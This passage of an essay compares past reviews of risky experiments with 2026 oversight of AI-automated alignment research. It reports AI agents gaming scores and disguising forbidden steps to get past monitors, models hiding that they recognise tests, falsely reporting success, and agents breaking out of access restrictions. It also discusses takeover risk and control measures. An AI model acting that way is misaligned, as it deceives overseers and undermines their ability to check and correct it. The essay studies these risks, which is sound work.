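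AI Impacts describes the other attempt, among researchers who search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. From about 2005, some of them wanted to send messages into space, while others feared attracting hostile attention and asked for a moratorium and a conference. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send messages, but never adopted it. Conferences in 2010 and 2015 ended without agreement, and someone sent a message as recently as 2017.

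Berg's committee asked for less than Szilard had. Grace notes that the committee kept its list of deferred experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it. Physicists who agreed to Szilard's request risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas biologists who waited could expect to do their experiments later. There are too few cases to tell how much each difference mattered.

### Reopening the question

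The reviewers of the LHC changed their reasoning several times without changing their conclusion, as Johnson recounts:

1. In 1999, during the Brookhaven affair, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
2. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could.
3. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but no experiment has confirmed.
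4. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned whether it happens.
5. CERN commissioned new work, which led to the 2008 study by Giddings and Mangano.
6. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, argued that a danger remained. Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points, but not all, in the days before the expected start of collisions.

Johnson thinks this history could be a sign of research that works backwards from the desired result. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Kent had used the same phrase in 2003, warning that nobody could defend treating every risk analysis as an exercise in justifying a foregone conclusion.

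On a more favourable reading, Ellis meant that cosmic rays had already settled the question, and he accepted that people had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid. The 2008 case was also much stronger than the 1999 one because it covered the possibility that Hawking radiation does not exist, so reopening the question improved the argument. But when reviewers lose one argument after another without becoming less confident, outsiders have trouble telling what would have changed the reviewers' minds.

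Reopening also improved the Brookhaven review, because the panel corrected its bounds and withdrew its reassuring description of them. The H5N1 board's second decision is harder to judge. Its members understood the experiments better by then, but a third of them still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper.

Two of the reviews lacked a rule for when to revisit their conclusions. Brookhaven's panel had considered only gold nuclei, but the laboratory did not reassess the collider when it began to use copper and uranium as well. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee for recombinant DNA, saw a similar gap in the NIH guidelines of 1976. He wrote in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir (2000) that the main trouble between 1976 and 1978 may have been the lack of a clear process for revising the guidelines, so that proposals to relax them could look like attempts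 to break them.

### A right verdict and a sound procedure

No catastrophe followed any of these reviews, but that is weak evidence that the reviewers did their job well. A careless reviewer who approves an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster will still see a safe outcome 999 times in 1,000, almost as often as a careful reviewer who approves only experiments with a chance below one in a billion. It may also be too early to know whether the Brookhaven collisions were safe. Staff there told Johnson that the collisions so far had caused "no issue", but a slow-growing strangelet might not have had noticeable effects yet.

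Smaller mistakes are better evidence, because people survive to investigate them. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units broke apart during a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built it, said his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed a simple balance of forces, both in the design and in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. Although those reviews were not about black holes, they show that competent people can check something four times and still miss an elementary error, a possibility that Ord and colleagues wanted safety reports to allow for. In 2008 a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 more magnet units.

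Each of the other reviews also contained an error that was discovered later. The Brookhaven panel misinterpreted its own bounds. The H5N1 board misjudged how dangerous the altered virus was. The scientists at Asilomar relied heavily on weakened bacteria that, according to Grace, were hardier than they had thought.

Grace therefore asks whether the Asilomar rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and the rules halve that rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the rules halve the problem. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the rules delay the destruction by about a month. She thinks the rules would have helped somewhat, but she is unsure whether they would have helped enough. She also doubts that the participants would have shut down a large part of their field on a mere suspicion of serious danger,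 because they wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation.

The biologists overestimated the danger, but they had little data, and their rules let researchers correct the estimate later. The physicists were probably right that their colliders were safe, but the first version of the Brookhaven review did not justify the confidence readers took from it. The physicists' reviews look better if judged by outcome alone, but the biologists' rules were better designed to cope with a mistake.

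### What a false alarm costs

Caution also slows research. Walters made one of the few estimates of the delay for recombinant DNA. He thought that Asilomar and the advisory committee together probably set the research back by two or three years "at the most", and that this delay was at least partly a prudent response to reasonable concerns. Walters helped to run the system he was judging, and he did not estimate the delay's financial cost or how many patients waited longer for a treatment.

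Some drawbacks are easier to see. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations after a halt that had lasted only months. He estimated that he spent at least half his time as director of NIH on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. He also wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and so "paradoxically hobbled" the effort to find out how large the risks were. The rules therefore delayed the evidence that would have justified relaxing them. Grace reports Baltimore's view that worry about artificial organisms probably drew attention away from natural ones that someone might use as weapons. But the conference also taught safer habits to scientists who had been careless with microbes, and those habits would have been useful even without recombinant DNA.

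The H5N1 pause delayed research by a year in most of the signatories' countries, and by longer in American laboratories, which were waiting for their funding rules. The harm from this delay is hard to measure because that would require estimating how many lives the delayed results might save, which the signatories had not done.

The benefit of a pause is also easy to overstate. If a laboratory stops for a year and then does the same experiment in the same way, it has only postponed the risk. A pause makes people safer only if researchers resume with better precautions or drop the experiment. Canada's decision to allow the work only at the highest biosafety level meets this condition.

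Kent concedes that stricter limits might delay or rule out some interesting experiments, and thinks science has to accept this. When people fear that his limits would halt progress, he asks them for specific examples. Recombinant DNA may be one. In 1975 nobody could have shown that a new bacterium had less than a 10⁻¹⁵ chance per year of killing everyone, so a strict application of his limit would have stopped the whole field over a danger that turned out to be almost non-existent. His approach suits colliders better, because physicists can use collisions that occur in nature to calculate a bound on the risk.

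False reassurance also does harm. Walters contrasts the biologists' openness with the over-optimistic assurances the public received about the safety of the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic, and of beef as evidence of mad cow disease grew.

### Who should have decided

The comparative studies agree that scientists should not be the only judges of their own experiments, but they disagree about who else should judge. Kent wants experts with no stake to take part and society to agree on limits beforehand. Johnson prefers the courts, arguing that government agencies are likely to misjudge catastrophic risks they create themselves and that judges with no special training may do better. Aidinoff and Kaiser want continuing democratic oversight, and write that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn lasting public trust.

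Grace is more impressed than Aidinoff and Kaiser by what scientists achieved informally. She credits the pause in research mostly to personal contacts and social pressure, which she says also helped keep people to the rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser call the biologists' self-policing a small part of a much larger process. The two accounts mostly cover different periods. Informal pressure was enough to hold the moratorium for seven months, when the field was small and the halt was temporary. The later rules had to last for years and protect people living near the laboratories, and by then NIH funding and local hearings mattered much more. Residents of Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities also debated their own rules.

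Johnson's proposal has the least evidence behind it. A judge would face the same shortage of independent experts as a laboratory director, and Johnson admits that the facts would be very hard to follow. But a judge can order a halt, which none of the four reviews could do. Opponents of Brookhaven's collider sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000, but neither case led to a meaningful review of whether the risk was acceptable.

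## Automated alignment research and how it is reviewed now

In all the cases so far, people designed and ran the experiments. In alignment research, AI systems now do some of both, and other AI systems check the results. In 2026, developers published several studies of such research, let outside reviewers into their offices and paused some of their own training.

### What the systems do

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work that people might hand over into three types:

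- Empirical research means designing and running experiments, for example to find out which training method improves a test score.
- Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt includes the design of tests here, and thinks it is often the hardest part.
- Direct alignment work means making a particular system more aligned, for instance by producing its training data.

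Today's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without instructions for each step, are best suited to experiments. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures in other models with little human help. In April Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its agents had outperformed people on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

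The most detailed study came out in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten failures to fix, one at a time. The list included deception, revealing private information, obeying harmful requests in disguise, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each failure the procedure was as follows:

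1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method. They wrote a short paper describing it before any result existed, so that they could not change the explanation to fit the outcome.
3. AI monitors read the code and compared it with the paper. They rejected methods that used test questions as training data or copied answers from a stronger model.
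4. The agent trained a small model with the method for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
6. The agent posted the result where the other four could read it, then started again, for up to 48 hours.

Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The results were averaged so that if a method brought no improvement on one of the tests, its score was zero. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best-scoring methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

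### Twenty-eight people and one attempt each

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to propose methods. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human method.

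This comparison favours the agents in several ways, most of which Chen and colleagues point out. People could not test an idea and revise it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. The scoring rule is also harsh on a single attempt, because a method that helps on four tests but not the fifth scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than the 28. Chen and colleagues therefore think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid each person.

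A monitor flagged suspicious records, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 was also the model doing the research, and it confirmed cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most cases, but warns that this way of detecting cheating may not work on future models.

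In a last experiment, Chen and colleagues used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 without most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit called Petri, against 72 per cent for the released model. Of the study's experiments, this one comes closest to the situation people worry about, in which one generation of AI systems shapes the next. But its result is weaker evidence than the others, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same type of audit that produced the score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training.

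### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much AI contributes to all its research and development, not only alignment. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at AL4 for 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was at AL5. The figures come from the company's internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard way to measure AI's contribution and that AI systems helped to rate work that AI systems had done.

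OpenAI made a similar claim in September. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

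Independent evidence is less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents in Anthropic's study did well, but they had a score to improve, whereas here people judged the quality of the research. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. The study is the second from CRUX, a project based at Princeton (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). Its leaders argue that standard tests can overstate or understate what a system can do, because they favour tasks that a computer can grade.

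### How one error could spread

Chen and colleagues argue that tasks with a fixed test are relatively safe to automate, because the test, not somebody's opinion, determines whether a method works. That protection depends on the test measuring the right thing. Suppose agents are looking for a way to make a model less deceptive:

1. An agent finds a training method that raises every score. The trained model has in fact learned to recognise tests, and it is honest only when it detects one.
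2. AI monitors read the code and find nothing wrong, because the agent followed the rules. The mistake is in what the tests measure.
3. The staff have hundreds of results to get through. They see good scores and accept the method without checking it independently, which is deferral.
4. The laboratory trains its next model with the method. That model also scores well, for the same reason.
5. The new model takes over from the old one as researcher and monitor. Staff use it to judge whether other models are honest, and it approves models that behave as it does.
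6. Later studies agree with the original result. To the staff this looks like repeated confirmation, although every study contains the same mistake.
7. The laboratory releases its models and publishes the method, and other developers adopt it.

Nobody has documented the whole sequence, but parts of it have happened. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Measurements of the model's internal activity showed signs that it recognised a test in 29 per cent of the records, but it mentioned this in only about 1 per cent. In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model better at recognising tests. Doing so would block step 1 if they could detect the change. After security incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that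 misalignment of this severity was present", and it has since added tests for that behaviour.

The sequence can happen through an honest mistake. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system with goals of its own could produce the same result deliberately. It could put dangerous knowledge or goals into training data, falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report harmful behaviour when grading another system.

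Staff could break the chain at step 3 by checking results themselves, but there is too much to check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents working continuously would produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. The true ratio depends on how fast and how continuously the agents work, but the number of agents is realistic, since Anthropic had about 30,000 running at once on its most-used platform in August.

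Anthropic has AI systems do most of the checking. An online monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews records afterwards. It flags one or two in every thousand, about 100,000 a week, and passes about 50 of those to people, who therefore see roughly one record in every one to two million this way. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses things, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

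### Is the risk worldwide?

Both sides can describe an outcome that would harm people everywhere, but they disagree about whether a laboratory could cause it this way without noticing in time to stop.

*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) gives one of the most serious estimates of the risk from AI. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method for training AI systems on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He believes that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of AI systems taking control would be roughly 50%, and that it would remain very high even with realistic government action. His main reason is that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. His estimate covers AI development as a whole,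 so it does not show how much of the danger comes from mistakes in alignment research.

Lermen thinks automation will speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on alignment, because it is easy to test whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but hard even to define honesty. AI systems would then become more powerful faster than people learned to control them. Today a laboratory that finds a fault can go back to an earlier model, retrain or stop, but Lermen warns that a system far more capable than people might prevent all three. He also reports a survey in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though they disagreed about when it would happen.

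Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of progress dramatically sped up by AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the passage in *AI #193*.

However, progress may slow down. Lermen's simple model, in which research speed grows in proportion to the ability of the systems doing it, assumes that shortages of chips, data or new ideas will not slow research, though he acknowledges that others think they could. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also considers a future in which the trend stalls, but thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far.

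Another argument is that mistakes would show up early. A model that is honest only in tests will mislead ordinary users, and someone may notice long before it can do anything catastrophic. Developers noticed the incidents of 2026, changed their tests and halted some of their work. Several companies also build rival systems, so one laboratory's mistake would not necessarily be repeated by the others.

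Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small.

Amodei's argument is compatible with Christiano's, since Christiano's estimate is for a world that makes few of those choices. The more important disagreement is about whether mistakes can be corrected. Mistakes in automated alignment research look correctable now, mainly because current systems are not capable enough to prevent correction. But Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how serious its problem was, and it learned more from the incidents themselves. A laboratory that discovers its errors through incidents depends on the first serious error being small enough to survive.

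### Who can stop the work

Several reviews of AI development now exist. In each one described below, the developer still decides whether to stop research, though monitors can block individual actions.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | The developer | Set conditions for training or release, which the developer can change |
| Monitoring of agents | Other AI systems, and staff for a few cases | Block single actions |
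| Investigation of the July 2026 incident | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems | Publish findings |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Four outside groups | Report to OpenAI and, within limits, to the public |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor and a committee of each company's board | Nothing that the law enforces |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | The two governments | Exchange information |

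A developer's framework typically lists dangerous abilities and the precautions each requires. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A framework may also call for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use. Google DeepMind has built tests for such a case that measure how well a model can act unobserved and how much it understands about its own situation. According to Lermen, the tests found no worrying levels of either ability in the models of 2025. On deferral to AI systems, Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on them to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.

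In August 2026, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved and reasoned when they broke into another company's systems during a test. METR takes no payment for its work on risk, although developers give it free access to their models. Such an investigation can explain what went wrong, but it starts after the damage. Peer review is also developing. Alignment Journal, a new publication, pays its reviewers and prints a summary of their comments, but a laboratory can still use results that it never submits for review.

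The White House announced the accord on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's headline described it as an agreement to "self-police". A few days earlier, the United States had announced the channel with China, along with a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. The channel could help one government warn the other, but it does not commit either to halt anything.

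### Outsiders with a desk

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

OpenAI had already tried a small version. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one person for three weeks in July and August to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and that they found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the faults affecting its working safeguards, but they had not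 verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups for a longer programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards good results). Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on site for six weeks and study how well those tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Of the four assessments, Transluce's comes closest to checking step 1 of the chain.

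Critics object that the access is much narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that reviewers learn from employees what they are missing. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

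### Pauses and waiting periods

Developers stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that month that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and many other uses of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model due in October. In November the company released newer models, which Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

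The developers chose when to begin each pause. When Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises Anthropic's view that one laboratory stopping alone would only change who leads, and that several laboratories in several countries would need to stop in a way that others could verify.

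Clymer and colleagues had proposed in April 2025 what developers should do before AI agents take over most research. Their paper came out of a workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. They made four recommendations:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, even when agents do the work.
2. They should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission.
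3. They should quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.
4. They should protect their software against theft by people or by the AI systems themselves.

The first two should be in place by the time losing its agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic's index can't show whether the company has reached that point, because it measures the share of work that AI does, not how much productivity the company would lose without it. Clymer and colleagues intended the thresholds, which are not binding, to help researchers and officials communicate.

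Amodei wants the law to go further. In his essay of 30 November, he proposes compulsory risk assessments and tests, evaluators inside every major developer, and authority to block a model whose safeguards are no longer adequate for its abilities. He also proposes a delay of 60 to 90 days before a highly capable new model can help to improve its successors. The delay would interrupt the spread of an error between steps 4 and 5, before the new model starts judging others.

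A delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the model. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day delay, which is less time than METR and Redwood spent on OpenAI's monitoring system and much less than Transluce's six weeks. The longer period Amodei wants in law would be long enough for either. Some politicians consider any such limit too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, and that Amodei still thinks a general halt is neither possible nor desirable.

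## Which features carry over to automated alignment research

When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, commentators turned to the history of biology. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (Fountain, 2026) describes the companies' difficulty as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does, and presents the Asilomar conference as a case where scientists solved one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the conference as evidence that high-risk research can continue under careful controls without sacrificing progress. Other writers think the comparison is misleading.

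### The argument over Asilomar

AI researchers have already borrowed the Asilomar name. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, held an AI conference at Asilomar and published 23 voluntary principles. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that the institute copied the 1975 conference's mistaken assumption that the people who build a technology should define the public debate about it. They add that many of the 1975 organisers attended a follow-up meeting 25 years later, which concluded that the model no longer worked because opinion on biotechnology had polarised and commercial interests had weakened scientists' claim to govern themselves.

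Oh, a physicist who once led Seoul National University, argues in *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?* that money is the main difference between genetic engineering in 1975 and AI now. Genetic engineering had little commercial value then, and Oh doubts that goodwill can hold when enormous sums are at stake. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) points out that scientists raised the alarm in the 1970s, whereas technology magnates are raising it now.

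Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risks of AI, but this has changed. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) reports that 1,370 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement by the end of August, warning that AI abilities might advance faster than people can understand or control them.

Some writers prefer other precedents. The same opinion piece cites gain-of-function research as a warning, because the US government funded it without adequate safeguards. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recommends as a model the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor.

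Virologists have disputed comparisons with their field. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, quotes Angela Rasmussen, who thinks AI companies talk about imaginary bioweapons to avoid scrutiny of their own products. Companies may well have such motives, but the philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that attacks on the motives of people who warn of a danger are mostly noise unless they affect how credible the warning is.

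*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons with nuclear weapons, notes that even a loose analogy can be useful, for instance as a lesson in what to avoid. It also lists the limits of reasoning from a single case and a possibly biased record. The reviews of worldwide-risk experiments have similar limits, since there are only a handful and none of the experiments caused a catastrophe. But most of the critics are arguing about Asilomar as a whole. A laboratory could reject self-government by scientists and still adopt one of the conference's working methods, so it makes sense to test the features separately.

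### Nature has not run this experiment

The physicists' most persuasive argument does not carry over. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays had already hit the Earth and the Sun with more energy than the collider would produce, and both had survived. There is no comparable natural precedent for AI systems doing AI safety research.

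The nearest substitute is the record of earlier AI systems, which contains no catastrophe. But those systems were less capable, so relying on their record is like using collisions between iron nuclei to judge the risk of collisions between gold nuclei, as the Brookhaven review did and Kent criticised.

A model's record may also be unrepresentative of how it behaves outside tests. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could build up a perfect record. The Moon's survival is better evidence because it did not depend on whether anyone was observing.

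Laboratories can still calculate a more modest bound. If people repeat 300 randomly chosen results and find no serious error, the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections puts the rate of serious errors below about 3 in 300, or 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 checks, or about 120 years of work for one person at eight hours per check. The bound covers only errors that the checkers can recognise.

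### Containing the agent and containing the mistake

Graded containment, which means matching precautions to the danger, carries over in part. A laboratory can cut agents off from the internet, limit their computing power and let them train only small models. Using a less capable model as the researcher is roughly like using a weakened bacterium. These barriers can fail, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

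Even perfect isolation would leave a bigger problem, because alignment research is meant to produce results for use outside the sealed system. If an agent invents a faulty training method inside it, the fault gets out when staff apply the method to the next model. Similarly, a secure laboratory could contain the altered H5N1 virus but not the published instructions for making it.

The Asilomar rules also rewarded researchers for making their experiments safer, and that incentive could carry over better than the barriers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. Experts may reasonably disagree about the answer to a fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies.

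A laboratory could let agents work freely on crisp tasks, have people repeat a sample of the results from harder ones, and forbid staff from relying on unchecked answers to the fuzziest ones. A researcher who found a clear test for a fuzzy question would then face lighter rules, much as a biologist did after switching to a safer vector.

Classification is the weak point, as it was in 1975. Bowkis and colleagues warn that tasks that look crisp often contain many judgment calls. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to present what it finds.

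### What a pause costs, and who pays

The 1974 moratorium held in a small field, for a short list of experiments that researchers could expect to do later. There are also few leading AI developers, so numbers alone would not prevent an agreement, but they would lose much more by waiting. Rodriguez points out that whenever one company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

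Governments have the same problem. Oh calls it a prisoner's dilemma because the United States and China each fear the other would break an agreement. Inspectors can watch uranium enrichment plants fairly easily, but Oh is uncertain whether they could monitor data centres as well.

The people who call for a pause may also not be the ones whose work would stop. The biologists and virologists who signed their moratoriums agreed to suspend their own experiments. The 2023 letter on AI had more than 30,000 signatures, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, but few of the signers could have stopped a training run. No pause followed, and Elon Musk, who had signed, started an AI company.

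In 2026 the call came from company leaders who could stop their own training. But Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics worry a slowdown could consolidate the leading laboratories' power just as others are trying to catch up.

A narrower pause would be less disruptive. A laboratory could keep selling its products and running experiments without relying on unchecked AI judgments. This would be closer to the short list of 1974 than to a halt in training. It would still put the laboratory at a disadvantage against a rival that skipped the checks, so it would probably need a law or an agreement that outsiders could verify.

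### Evidence produced by the system under review

The collider reviewers drew their evidence from the Moon, the stars and other accelerators, none of which had anything to do with the new machine. An AI laboratory may rely on its current model for the research that shows its next model to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues describe the process as a sequence:

1. Agent N works with human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent N+1.
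2. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
3. If the estimate is good enough, Agent N+1 joins the research staff.
4. It then helps to assess Agent N+2, and people hand over a larger share of the work each time.

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that scheming agents sabotage the assessment, and argue that even honest agents could produce one that is convincing and badly wrong. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty. Someone then has to judge how much can be learned from the substitutes and combine many pieces of evidence that may share a hidden assumption. For example, ten papers that support the safety of Agent N+1 may all be wrong if they assume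 the same false theory of how models behave.

People make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find:

- Developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be those that human reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not expect. One might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which tells the model under test what the researchers are looking for.
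- Agents that share the same training are likely to share the same blind spots.
- Future safety arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium they had thought light travelled through, after experiments and a better theory undermined it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research cannot safely rely on later correction, because a laboratory might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

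This is less true of today's models, whose failures are frequent but often easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Developers can learn from failures like these. The argument is much stronger for a system that can hide its failures or whose first failure could cause irreversible harm.

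Reviewers can reduce their dependence on the system by asking it questions they can already answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends, so that people know results the model has not seen. They also propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Chen and colleagues suggest having automated researchers work on making AI reasoning easier to monitor. This could help, but people would again rely on AI systems to improve the checks on AI systems.

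### A review needs a date

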